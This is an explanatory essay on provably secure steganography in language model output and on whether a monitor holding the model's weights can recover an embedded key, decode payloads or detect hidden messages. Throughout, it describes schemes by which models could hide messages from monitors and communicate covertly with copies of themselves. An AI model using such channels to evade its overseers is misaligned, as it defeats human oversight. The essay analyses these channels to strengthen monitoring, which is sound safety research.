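# Whether access to a model's weights defeats steganographic keys stored in them

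## What a steganographic key in the weights is, and what a monitor can see

Steganography hides a message, called the payload, inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer cannot tell it is there. Text that carries no payload is called cover text. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide the fact that a secret message was sent. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) describes how prisoners and spies in the Second World War wrote in invisible ink or hid a message in the first character of each sentence of a love letter. Postal censors responded by crossing out long strings of digits, and sometimes whole innocent paragraphs.

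Language models are well suited to steganography because they build text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do about equally well, so the choice among them can carry information. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, hid about 0.79 bits per token in the output of a Mistral model with some seven billion parameters, or roughly 80 characters in an 800-token reply. A detector they trained on examples with and without hidden messages did no better than chance.

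Methods like this one have been proven secure against any practical test for the payload, provided the observer lacks a secret key that the sender and receiver share. In the published schemes, an ordinary program outside the language model holds the key and picks the tokens. But a model might hide the payload itself, and the key could then be stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes.

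Suppose a company has a language model write a weekly summary of its engineering work. The summaries read normally, but the model chooses between natural wordings ("the team fixed", "engineers repaired") by a rule that depends on a 128-bit number. Another copy of the model reads the summaries and applies the same rule to recover an unrelated sentence. The company's monitor, which checks the model for hidden messages, has every summary and a full copy of the weights. The 128-bit number, called the embedded key, is somewhere in that copy because the network computes with it. Can the monitor find the key, or use it without finding it?

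### The distinguishing game

A secret key is a string of random bits that only the communicating parties know. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of 128 bits, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Cryptographers therefore ask what an observer could do with efficient algorithms rather than with unlimited time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Trying every key is not efficient, since each extra bit doubles the work.

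Cryptographers define "cannot tell" with a game based on a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983, in which two prison inmates plan an escape through letters that the warden reads. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford made the warden's rules exact. The warden gets a sealed box that contains either the steganographic encoder, with a fresh random key, or a plain source of cover text. The warden may submit any message, along with any history of earlier communication. The encoder answers with text that hides the message, while the plain source ignores the message and answers with cover text of the same length. After some number of rounds, the warden must say which of the two is in the box.

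An algorithm D that plays the warden's part is a distinguisher, and its advantage measures how much better than guessing it does:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D outputs "hidden" given payload] − Pr[D outputs "hidden" given cover] |

A distinguisher that flags 90% of the texts with payloads and 10% of the cover texts has an advantage of 0.8. One that flags every text has an advantage of zero, because it flags cover texts as often as texts with payloads. A method is secure if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, meaning the advantage shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length as the key gets longer.

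These rules are generous to the warden, who knows the method and the probabilities of ordinary text, and even picks the payloads. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A method that many people use will eventually leak and is hard to replace, while a key is short and easy to change. In the game of Hopper and colleagues, the warden is therefore uncertain only about the key and whether the box hides messages.

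### Where the proofs need the monitor to lack the key

Most of these schemes rest on a pseudorandom function or a close relative of one. A pseudorandom function F_K has a key K, and its outputs look random to any efficient observer without K. It is defined by another game with a box, which contains either F_K for a random K or a truly random function. The observer sends in inputs and gets outputs back. F is pseudorandom if no efficient observer can tell the two cases apart with more than negligible advantage. Anyone who has K can compute F_K directly and predict every output. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and cryptographers widely believe that there are.

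Pang and Bai prove their scheme secure by turning the encoder into ordinary sampling, one change at a time. The real encoder uses the key to generate random-looking numbers, uses those numbers to assign a token to each candidate message, and emits the token assigned to the actual message. The proof first replaces the keyed numbers with truly random ones. Next, the encoder ignores the message and emits any one of the sampled tokens. Finally, it draws only one token, which is how the model normally writes. Dropping the message and the spare samples doesn't change the distribution of the text, because each independent sample from the model has the same distribution. So a monitor could detect only the replacement of keyed numbers with random ones, and to do that it would have to distinguish pseudorandom numbers from random ones. By definition, no efficient algorithm can do that without the key.

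That one step depends entirely on the monitor not knowing the key. Hopper and colleagues' proof relies on the same assumption at the same point, where it converts any successful warden into an attack on the pseudorandom function with exactly the same advantage.

Give the monitor the key and the game is over in one round. The monitor submits a random 20-bit message, runs the decoder on whatever comes back, and outputs "hidden" if its own message comes out. With payload text this happens almost every time. Cover text has nothing to do with the message, so there it happens about once in a million tries, and the monitor's advantage is all but 1. (Outside the game a monitor does not choose the payload. It needs some other sign that a decoded string is real, such as readable English or a sufficiently long check value at the end.)

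Hopper and colleagues caution that their proofs hold only if the sender can draw perfect samples of cover text. A human letter-writer cannot do this, but a program that uses a language model comes much closer, because the model gives an explicit probability for every possible next token.

The standard setting also gives the monitor the language model. Pang and Bai's warden knows the scheme, the model and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and lacks only the key. This division makes sense when the key is stored outside the model. Once the key is in the weights, the model file given to the monitor also contains the secret. The proofs are still correct, but they no longer apply, because they assume a monitor without the key. It is unclear whether this monitor has the key, since it may hold a file that uses the key without being able to write the key down.

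### Levels of access

What a monitor can do depends on its level of access. The table lists five levels, and each includes the abilities of the rows above it.

| What the monitor has | What this adds |
|---|---|
| The text | Statistical tests on what the model wrote |
| Chosen inputs | Asking the model questions, repeating a prompt many times, rewording a suspect text and checking whether a reader still reacts to it |
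| Activations | The internal values that the network computes while it writes or reads a text |
| Weights | Every activation on any input, the exact probability of every token, and the freedom to alter the network or search it for a key |
| Weights and training record | Comparison with earlier versions of the model, and a search of the training data for examples that taught the hiding |

Black-box access lets a monitor read the model's text and choose its inputs. White-box access here means access to the full architecture and weights, but not the training record. Papers divide these categories differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data and the pipeline that produced the model in white-box access, whereas *Access Denied* (2025) describes a typology that puts documentation and internal evaluations in a separate category, "outside-the-box"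 access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists activations, weights and checkpoint histories separately, which suits the present question better because a checkpoint from before the key was added gives the monitor a basis for comparison that the finished weights don't contain.

Few monitors have all of this. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner, and an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs and outputs. So unless the weights are openly published, a monitor that has them will mostly be the developer or someone the developer has given access.

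### Four ways to defeat a key

"Defeating the key" could mean any of four things:

- recovering the key string, so that the monitor can write down the 128 bits (key extraction);
- obtaining a working decoder, a program that turns the model's texts into payloads, whether or not anyone can point to the key inside it;
- telling whether the model hides messages at all;
- decoding one given message.

If the same key is used to hide and read messages, a monitor that recovers the key string and knows the method can usually build a decoder. In a public-key scheme, recovering the sender's key is not enough, because that key can't decode messages. A monitor can also have a decoder without knowing the key. In the company's case, the copy of the model that reads the summaries is already a decoder, and the monitor can run it as often as it likes. The difficulty is extracting the decoded sentence, since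 the network may act on it without ever printing it.

Detecting whether the model hides messages is a different problem from the distinguishing game, which is about texts. A monitor might find the mechanism in the network that hides messages and conclude that the model uses steganography, but still not know which of a year's 52 summaries carry a payload. Or it might read one payload from the activations as the model writes it, but learn nothing that helps with last month's summaries.

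Which of these a monitor needs depends on why it is looking. A company deciding whether to keep the model running only has to know whether the model hides messages. An investigator working on a leak needs the message hidden in one particular summary. Even if a theorem proves that nobody can extract the key string, the monitor still has three other ways to succeed.

### Present in the weights, but not necessarily computable

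A monitor with access to the model's weights has enough information to find the key, because the key is stored in them. With unlimited time, the monitor could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep the one that fits the model's behaviour. Whether it can find the key in practice also depends on how much computation that takes.

The everyday example is a product of two large primes. A computer can multiply them in a tiny fraction of a second, and the product determines them completely, since no other pair of primes gives the same number. But recovering the primes from the product can be enormously hard, and RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on that. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number that anyone could download. Its two prime factors were "in" the number all along, but nobody had publicly found them until September 2026. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the factors, which have 135 digits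 each and can be checked with one multiplication. He found them with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

The difficulty of such a problem depends on the best known algorithm, which can change. After RSA-896 was factored, Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still put 2048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another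 common basis for encryption, is affected. Factoring may therefore be a poorer example of a hard problem than it seemed a few months earlier. The steganographic proofs do not depend on factoring in particular, because Hopper and colleagues need only that some one-way function exists.

The comparison has a more serious limit, because a model with an embedded key has to compute with it every time it hides or reads a message, whereas nobody has to use the factors of RSA-896 while others watch. A monitor with the weights can stop the model's computation at any point and inspect every number in it. If the key is stored as a plain row of 128 values, the monitor may be able to read it off. For the key to stay secret, the network has to use it in a form that doesn't reveal it at any step.

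Cryptographers call this program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves identically but its workings are hard to learn from its code. A neural network is a program, and its weights are most of the code. Someone might deliberately disguise a key in the weights, with a proof that it is hard to extract, or training might entangle the key with everything else so thoroughly that nobody knows how to extract it. In the second case, nothing guarantees that the key will stay hidden, and a better method of analysis could reveal it.

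## Secret-key and public-key steganography when the monitor holds the sender's weights

In 2002, Hopper and colleagues presented the first general steganographic scheme with a security proof. Their contribution was the proof, since the method was older apart from small differences. The scheme's only secret is the key of a pseudorandom function, so it is easy to see what changes when a monitor gets that key or a program that uses it.

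### Hiding one bit at a time

The sender and the receiver share a key K and a counter N, which goes up by one after every block of text. A block can be a phrase, a sentence or a whole email. The pseudorandom function F_K takes the counter and a block and returns a single bit. To hide a bit m, the sender follows four steps:

1. Draw a block from the distribution of ordinary text, given what has come before.
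2. Compute F_K(N, block). If the result is m, send the block.
3. Otherwise, draw a second block and send it, whatever its bit is.
4. Add one to N and go on to the next bit.

The technique is called rejection sampling because the sender rejects a first draw that has the wrong bit. The receiver decodes the message by computing F_K(N, block) for each block that arrives. This requires the key and the counter, but no language model or record of the earlier text.

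Suppose the model that writes the company's weekly summary is hiding a 1. It draws "the team fixed the login page", and the function gives 0. So it draws again, gets "engineers repaired the login page" and sends that. The receiver reads the right bit only if the function gives 1 for the new wording.

The first draw has the right bit half the time. When it doesn't, the second draw can help only if it is a different block, since the same block would have the same wrong bit, and a different block is right half the time. Hopper and colleagues therefore get

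Pr[correct bit] = 1/2 + 1/4 × Pr[the two draws differ]

The accuracy is about 3/4 when the draws almost never coincide. The scheme requires every block to have a probability below one half, which keeps the accuracy above 5/8. The sender uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can recover the payload even if many bits are wrong.

The sender stops after two draws because more would distort the text. The conference version of the scheme allowed as many draws as the key has bits, but Hopper and colleagues corrected a small error in the construction in the full version, which allows only two. Suppose a sentence has three possible wordings, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. If the sender keeps drawing until the bit fits, the rarest wording turns up about 26% of the time, because whenever it is the only one with the right bit, the sender draws until it appears.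 A warden who knew the usual frequencies could notice this by counting, without any key.

### Why the text looks ordinary without the key

With two draws there is no distortion if F_K is modeled as a truly random function, which flips a fair coin for each pair of counter value and block. Consider a block that has probability p in cover text. The sender draws this block first and finds that its coin matches the payload bit with probability p/2. Half the time, the sender has to draw again and sends whatever comes up, which is this block with probability p, adding another p/2. The total probability is p, as in cover text, for any payload.

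Now suppose that some warden could still detect the scheme without the key. Hopper and colleagues turn this warden into an attack on the pseudorandom function. The attacker has a box that contains either F_K or a truly random function, and it runs the warden as a subroutine. Whenever the warden asks for a message to be encoded, the attacker carries out the four steps and gets each function value from the box. If the box contains F_K, the warden sees real hidden messages. If it contains a random function, the warden sees text with exactly the distribution of cover text. The attacker then gives the warden's answer as its own, so the two have the same advantage:

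Adv(warden against the scheme) = Adv(attacker against F)

The attacker needs only slightly more running time than the warden, to do the sampling. The argument also holds only if the counter never repeats. If it repeated, the same block would get the same bit a second time, and the coin flips would no longer be independent.

None of this applies to a warden that has K, which could check the function values for itself.

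### What the monitor sees with the key

Suppose the sender's error-correcting code is simple repetition, with each payload bit hidden in three consecutive blocks. The counter is different each time, so the function gives fresh values, and each of the three decoded bits is right with probability 3/4. All three agree if they are all right or all wrong:

(3/4)³ + (1/4)³ = 27/64 + 1/64 = 43.75%

In cover text, the decoded bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all three bits in a triple agree 25% of the time. A monitor with the key can decode a text and count the triples that agree, without knowing the payload or being able to make sense of it. The table shows the results for texts with 100 triples (300 blocks) if the monitor flags every text in which at least 35 triples agree.

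| | Payload, right key | Cover text, right key | Payload, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a triple agrees | 43.75% | 25% | 25% |
| Average number that agree | 43.75 | 25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Texts flagged | about 97% | about 1.6% | about 1.6% |

The monitor's advantage is about 0.95 with the right key and zero with a wrong one, because the wrong function's values are unrelated to the sender's choices and the decoded bits are random whether or not there is a payload. More text doesn't help, since about a quarter of the triples would still agree even if the monitor decoded a million of them with the wrong key. The proof also rules out every other efficient test that a monitor without the key could try.

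The sender can't easily avoid this by repeating less, because the monitor's test detects the same redundancy that the receiver needs to read the message. A majority vote over three blocks gives the receiver the right bit only 84% of the time, so a real message would need more repetition or a better code. By Claude Shannon's coding theorem, even the best code needs more than five blocks per payload bit when each block is read correctly 3/4 of the time.

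*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) found a similar gap for AI agents that disclose private information while their messages follow the same distribution as honest ones. A monitor with access to the agent's rule for selecting messages reached an AUC of 0.645 on single messages, against a predicted ceiling of 0.671. (AUC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Over 16 messages, the weak signals again added up quickly and the same monitor reached 0.972, while generic monitors stayed near chance.

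### Running the decoder without extracting the key

The triple test requires the values of F_K on the blocks the monitor has, but not the key string itself, so the monitor can use any program that computes those values. If the company's monitor has a receiver that prints the decoded bits, it can feed in a summary and count the triples that agree without learning any of the 128 bits of the key. Disguising the key, however well, therefore doesn't prevent the test.

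A monitor can also use the sender's weights to decode messages, even if no receiver is available. The sender has to compute F_K(N, block) to decide whether to keep its first draw. So a monitor that controls the sender can set the payload bit to 1 and supply a block from last month's summary as the first draw. If the sender keeps the block, the block encodes 1, and if it draws again, the block encodes 0. The monitor can decode the whole summary by repeating this for every block.

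A language model might do all of this inside the network instead of drawing blocks one at a time, in which case the evidence is in its output probabilities. When about half of the ordinary probability belongs to blocks with the right bit, the two-draw rule makes each of those blocks about 1.5 times as likely as usual and each of the others about half as likely. A monitor with the weights can compare the probabilities under payload 0 with those under payload 1 to work out the bit of every candidate block. To do this, it has to find out how the model receives its payload, which is simple if the payload comes in the prompt but harder if the model makes it up internally.

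The monitor must also give the decoder the right input. It must split the text into the same blocks the sender used, but a summary pasted into another document may have lost its original spacing or line breaks. If the receiver decodes only after a particular instruction, the monitor needs that instruction too.

A monitor that doesn't know the counter's value can try many values in turn, but 100 triples are too few for that. At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, a thousand wrong values would produce about 16 false alarms. With 1,000 triples and a threshold of 340, a wrong value gives a false alarm less than once in a billion tries, while a text with a payload almost always passes. The monitor could then test a million values and still trust a hit. The search is feasible because a counter that goes up by one per block stays fairly small, whereas there are far too many 128-bit keys to search the same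 way.

Decoding takes more information in newer schemes for language models than in the old one. In *Shifting-Merging* (2025), the decoder uses the key, the model and the preceding text, because it has to recompute the probabilities the sender used. Pang and Bai likewise assume both sides can compute the full next-token distribution. A monitor with the weights has the model, but it may not have the prompt. If the company doesn't keep the prompts behind its weekly summaries, the monitor may be unable to decode the summaries even with the key.

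And if the receiver acts on the payload without printing it, the monitor has to look inside the network to read it.

### A sender that has only a public key

The sender's weights can work as a decoder because hiding and reading use the same key. Public-key encryption uses two different keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it, and no efficient method is known for computing the secret key from the public one. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) gave the first provably secure way to do steganography with public keys. In its example, a government employee wants to leak a story to a newspaper reporter. The reporter can print a public key in the paper every day, so the employee never has to publish anything or agree on a secret in advance.

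The sender encrypts the payload with the public key, producing a string of bits called the ciphertext. To hide each bit, it draws documents (the equivalent of blocks in the older scheme) until a function f outputs that bit or it reaches a limit on the number of draws. The function has no key, and everyone knows it, including the monitor. The receiver applies f to each document it receives, reassembles the ciphertext and decrypts it with the secret key.

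Anyone can therefore read the ciphertext out of the text, so security depends on the ciphertext looking like random bits. The function f must also be balanced, giving 0 for about half of ordinary documents, weighted by probability, and 1 for the rest. If both conditions hold, the sender picks from each half of the distribution about half the time, so the output is distributed like ordinary text. Many draws do no harm here, unlike in the secret-key scheme, because f is fixed and balanced and the randomness comes from the ciphertext.

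The theorem of von Ahn and Hopper covers a warden that knows the public key and chooses the payloads:

Adv(warden) ≤ Adv(against the encryption) + (number of documents) × ε

The first term measures how well an efficient attacker with the public key can tell ciphertexts from random bits. In the second term, ε is the largest amount by which f can depart from an even split. If f gives 1 for 51% of ordinary documents, then over 10,000 documents it gives about 5,100 ones for cover text but about 5,000 for text with payloads, because a ciphertext is about half ones. A monitor can detect this difference of two standard deviations by counting. Von Ahn and Hopper show that one can construct an f with negligible bias by grouping documents, provided the text never becomes entirely predictable.

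Ordinary public-key encryption doesn't always meet the condition on ciphertexts. Some well-known schemes have ciphertexts from a recognisable set of numbers, so an observer can tell them from random bits without decrypting them. Von Ahn and Hopper construct suitable schemes from several standard assumptions, including the existence of trapdoor one-way permutations. These are functions that rearrange a set of strings and are easy to reverse only with a secret. Von Ahn and Hopper knew of no proof that every secure form of public-key encryption would be enough for public-key steganography. Secret-key steganography needs only a one-way function.

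Public-key steganography is thus more vulnerable to advances in codebreaking, such as the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. RSA is the best-known candidate for a trapdoor permutation, and a sender that uses it might need to switch to post-quantum encryption with ciphertexts that look random. Even without such discoveries, an observer with unlimited time could always break the scheme, because the public key determines the secret one.

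### What the sender's weights still reveal

If the sender holds only the public key, its weights contain no decoding key. A monitor that understood the network perfectly could recover the public key, the function f and the encryption procedure, but the theorem would still apply to the finished texts because it already assumes the warden has all three. By contrast, when a secret key is disguised inside an encryption program, the file contains the key and only the disguise protects it.

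The monitor may still learn that the model hides messages, because an encryption procedure whose output controls the choice of wording has no obvious innocent purpose. Von Ahn and Hopper describe a related trick in which the maker of steganography software builds in a public key, so that the hidden messages secretly carry the user's own key to the maker. They prove that nobody can detect this from the software's inputs and outputs, but the proof doesn't cover someone who reads the code and finds the extra encryption step. Finding a public key alone would be weak evidence, since a key that appears on many websites could end up in a model's weights through its training text.

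The public key also lets the monitor write hidden messages. It could hide an instruction in an innocent-looking text, send it to a suspected receiver and see whether the receiver obeys. Von Ahn and Hopper consider wardens that probe the receiver in this way. Their defence is to have the sender sign each message with a secret key, so that the receiver ignores anything without a valid signature. But if the sender is a model with that signing key in its weights, a monitor that extracts the key can forge valid messages and find out who responds to them, although it still can't decode real ones.

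A warden might also alter a genuine message on its way to the receiver and check whether it still decodes. Von Ahn and Hopper could prove security against this only by treating a hash function as an ideal random function. *On Steganographic Chosen Covertext Security* later gave a scheme that doesn't need that idealisation. Its security relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees the numbers gᵃ and gᵇ, computed in a suitable number system, can't tell gᵃᵇ from a random number of the same kind.

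None of these proofs guarantees that the hidden message will survive if the monitor rewrites the text. Von Ahn and Hopper stress that their schemes resist detection but not disruption. A monitor that can't decode the summaries could have another program rephrase them, or restrict them to a fixed format. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* proves that a suitably restricted format can limit what the messages leak without changing any of the receiver's decisions, even if the sender and receiver share a key.

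### A receiver with the same weights, or a key in the prompt

In the company's case, the receiver is another copy of the same model. If it can decode using only its weights, the secret key must be in those weights. The sender's weights are identical, so they contain the key too. Public-key encryption then gives no extra protection against a monitor that has the model file, because the file includes a working decoder. It helps only if the sender and the receiver differ in something that the monitor doesn't have.

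Models can already learn to communicate with copies of themselves in a simple setting. In *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, Liu trained Qwen3.6-27B to hide one bit and decode it again, using the same weights for sender and receiver. After 20 training steps, decoding was perfect in all ten runs. In control runs where the sender couldn't see the bit, accuracy was about 55%, close to chance. Liu doesn't claim that the model evaded a monitor or that the channel was robust. A monitor with the trained weights could also run the receiver itself.

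The key could also come from the prompt. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an agent's local knowledge, which is in its input, from its global knowledge, which is in its weights. It also describes two kinds of monitor. One reads all the messages that agents send each other, while the other can also read each agent's internal state and simulate the agent from its weights. If the secret key is in the receiver's prompt, the weights alone don't help with decoding, and a monitor that reads only messages doesn't have the key, but the more powerful monitor can read it in the prompt.

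A key in a prompt is usually much easier to find than one in the weights. A prompt of 10,000 characters has fewer than 10,000 places where a 32-character key could begin, and the monitor can try all of them with the triple test or, in the public-key scheme, by decrypting. The key is harder to find if the model computes it from the prompt by some rule, for instance from the file names in the prompt. The monitor then needs both the prompt and the rule, which is in the weights.

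Two agents can create a shared key as they talk. In the steganographic key exchange of von Ahn and Hopper, one side chooses a secret number a and hides gᵃ in its messages, and the other chooses b and hides gᵇ. Each can then compute gᵃᵇ, their shared key. With a prime modulus of 2,048 bits, each side hides 2,047 bits, one per document. The monitor can read both hidden numbers because the extraction function f is public, but under the Diffie–Hellman assumption it can't compute the key from them.

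A language model, however, needs its secret number again when the reply arrives. It can store the number in its notes, where a monitor with access to the agent's state may find it. Or it can recompute the number from the weights and the conversation, which a monitor with both can also do.

### The payload before encryption

The public-key theorem applies only to finished text, so it doesn't cover a monitor that watches the sender's computation. The sender must have a message before it can encrypt it, so at some point the computation contains information about the unencrypted message. For example, if the model decides to pass on the name of a company that its employer plans to buy, the name has to influence the ciphertext. If the model uses an outside program to encrypt the name, the name may appear in plain text in the request to that program.

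When the encryption happens inside the network, the monitor can look for the payload in the activations. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that probes built without knowledge of the encoding scheme recovered secrets from a model's activations. The monitor can also test a suspected payload by changing the part of the activations that seems to hold it, keeping everything else the same, and applying f to the output to see whether the ciphertext changes.

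In an ordinary language model, the activations depend only on the weights and on the tokens that the model has read or written so far. A monitor with the weights, the original prompt and the full output, including any private reasoning, can therefore run the text through the network again, even a month later, and recreate the activations, apart from small numerical differences. It doesn't need the decoding key to do this, but it does need the logs, because it can't repeat the computation without the prompt.

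The same logs can also undermine the encryption by exposing the random bits it relies on. Secure public-key encryption mixes fresh random bits into every message, so that encrypting the same words twice gives different ciphertexts. Without these bits, a monitor could encrypt a guess and compare the result with the ciphertext in the text. The warden in von Ahn and Hopper's theorem never sees them. But a network is a fixed calculation, so it has to take random bits from its prompt, from an outside program or from the random choice of earlier tokens. If the monitor has recorded all of these and worked out how the model uses them, it can test whether last month's summary hid a particular name. This works for a short list of likely messages, but not for a long message the monitor can't guess.

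Reading the payload from the activations is more general, but the monitor has to recognise it there. The network may spread the payload over many values, or combine choosing and encrypting it so that it never appears in readable form. A designer who wanted to guarantee that the monitor couldn't read the payload would have to disguise the whole computation from the prompt to the ciphertext, not just a key.

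## A function whose key can be recovered from any program that computes it

The best disguise for a key would make the model's weights useless for anything except running the model. A monitor could still send in inputs and look at outputs, but it would learn nothing more by studying the weights. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; result first published in 2001) proves that no method achieves it for every program. The proof constructs functions whose secrets anyone can recover from any program that computes them. Some of these functions are encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions that are secure against everyone who lacks the code.

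### What a perfect disguise would guarantee

An obfuscator takes a program P and returns a new program O(P). Barak and colleagues require that O(P) compute the same function as P, and that it be at most polynomially larger and slower. They also require that the code be no more useful than queries. For every efficient attacker A that reads O(P), there must be an efficient simulator S that does as well by sending inputs to P and looking at the outputs:

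| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S = 1, using only queries to P] | is negligible

The attacker here outputs a single bit, such as a guess at the first bit of the key. If it could output more, the definition would be trivially impossible to meet, because an attacker with the code could print it, while nobody can write a working program for a pseudorandom function from its answers to queries. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version of the requirement to prove that even this version is impossible.

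If the guarantee held for the company's model, reading the weights would not help the monitor find the 128-bit key, because queries to a pseudorandom function don't reveal its key. The triple test would still work, because it needs only queries.

### A locker and a tester

The counterexample uses two random 128-bit strings, α and β, and two functions. The locker outputs β if its input is α, and zeros for every other input. The tester takes a program as its input, runs it on α and checks whether β comes out:

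locker(x) = β if x = α, otherwise 00…0

tester(program) = 1 if program(α) = β, otherwise 0

Someone who can only query these functions has no practical way to learn α or β, or even to tell the locker from a function that always outputs zeros. Every input to the locker is a guess at α, and q guesses succeed with probability about q/2¹²⁸. The tester doesn't help, because a program written without knowledge of β maps α to β with probability 1/2¹²⁸.

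Someone who has code for the locker can feed it to the tester, which outputs 1. For code that always outputs zeros, the tester outputs 0 (unless β is all zeros). The attacker has learned a bit that queries could not provide, so the guarantee fails. The attack works however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambled the locker, because neither the attacker nor the tester has to understand the code. A program is a short description of what a function does on all 2¹²⁸ inputs, and the attacker can give that description to another program, whereas a list of answers to queries covers only a few of the inputs.

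This example needs two programs, but the definition requires the obfuscator to protect only one. Barak and colleagues therefore merge the locker and the tester into a single program with a switch. The attacker makes two copies of the obfuscated program, sets one to act as the locker and the other as the tester, and feeds the first to the second. If the tester is built to output a secret instead of a 1, the attacker gets the secret.

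### From programs to circuits

The tester has to accept programs of any length. A neural network with a fixed input size can't, and neither can a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with a set number of input and output bits. Both copies of a merged circuit are the same size, and a circuit's description is longer than its input, so the locker copy's description is always too long to be an input to the tester copy.

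Barak and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker bring in the locker one gate at a time, with encryption to keep α hidden. Their new tester holds an encryption key and does three things:

1. It gives out the bits of α, each encrypted separately.
2. It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation, such as AND, and returns an encryption of the result.
3. It takes 128 encrypted bits and outputs α if they decrypt to β.

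An attacker that has a circuit for the locker can run it on α without knowing α. It asks for the encrypted bits of α and works through the circuit gate by gate. If a gate computes the AND of input bits 3 and 7, the attacker submits those two ciphertexts with the operation AND and receives the gate's output, also encrypted. The locker outputs β on α, so after the last gate the attacker has an encryption of β. It submits this to the tester and receives α.

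An attacker limited to queries can use the same tester, but it can't work through the locker's computation because it doesn't know the gates. It also can't read α from the ciphertexts, provided the encryption is secure. Secure encryption exists if one-way functions do.

Barak and colleagues add another locker to expose the rest of the program. It also opens on α, and it outputs the tester's original code along with a secret string γ. An attacker can then reconstruct the entire original program from any circuit that computes the combined function, in time roughly quadratic in the circuit's running time. γ looks random to anyone who can only query the function.

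A quadratic-time attack could still require a lot of computation on a language model. A model with seven billion weights does about seven billion multiplications and additions per token, or very roughly 10¹³ gate operations. If the attacker needed one run of the model for each gate, the attack would take around 10²³ arithmetic operations, comparable to training a model of that size. A large developer could do that much computation, and a monitor that had located the locker within the network could skip most of it.

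If factoring certain large numbers is hard, the counterexample also works for threshold circuits of constant depth, so the designer can't avoid it by using a simpler kind of network. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron, and constant depth means the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the key.

### Keys that every implementation gives away

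Barak and colleagues use γ to turn any secure encryption scheme into one that leaks its key to anyone who has the code. Each ciphertext in the new scheme contains the ordinary encryption of the message, the output of the unobfuscatable function on that message, and the key XORed with γ. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the key starts with 1011 and γ with 0110, the ciphertext contains 1101. An outsider learns nothing from this, because γ could be anything. But someone with any program for the encryption can extract γ and XOR it with 1101 to recover 1011.

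They also construct pseudorandom functions that leak their keys. They replace the lockers' zeros with pseudorandom values and use encryption whose ciphertexts look random. The resulting functions are still pseudorandom to anyone who can only query them, but a single algorithm recovers the key from any circuit that computes one. So if secure encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions exist, some of them leak their keys from every implementation.

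Hopper and colleagues' steganographic scheme could use such a function, with small changes to the format of the function's inputs and outputs. Their proof requires only that the function be pseudorandom, so a monitor that sees just the text still couldn't detect the payloads. But a monitor with access to weights that compute the function could always recover the key, no matter how the designer or the training process had arranged those weights.

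The theorem applies only if the weights compute the whole function. The recovery algorithm sends in strange inputs, such as ciphertexts paired with logical operations, and needs correct answers. The company's model has to compute the function only for ordinary phrases about engineering. A network that learned the right bits for those phrases might output nonsense for everything else, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

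Barak and colleagues extend the proof to obfuscated programs that give a wrong answer on any particular input with a small probability ε. The attack's queries depend on the program's own gates, so a malicious obfuscator could place errors on the inputs the attack will query. To prevent this, the attacker randomises its queries. Each gate query involves two hidden bits and one of 16 possible operations, which makes 64 cases, so it fails with probability at most 64ε. For a circuit of a million gates, this bound no longer guarantees the attack any chance of success once ε exceeds about one in 64 million, and neural networks usually make far more errors than that.

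*On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) constructs functions that nobody can obfuscate, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist, even if the obfuscated program has to be right on only slightly more than half of all inputs. But those inputs are uniformly random strings, which are almost never English phrases. A network that had learned the function only on ordinary text might do no better than chance on such strings.

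### What the theorem leaves open for ordinary ciphers

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". An engineer trying to hide a key would be unlikely to choose a function with a built-in tester for its own code. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether someone could hide the key of a particular cipher such as AES, the most widely used encryption standard.

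Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, draw the same distinction. White-box cryptography aims to keep users from extracting the key in an encryption program, even when they control the machine that runs it. They built an artificial encryption scheme that is secure against queries but whose key can be extracted from any program that implements it, so no general tool can protect every secure encryption scheme. The same scheme can be secure if the program runs only with a particular hardware device, because copying the code is then not enough.

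Other schemes do have safe white-box programs, including any public-key scheme, such as the one that von Ahn and Hopper's sender uses.

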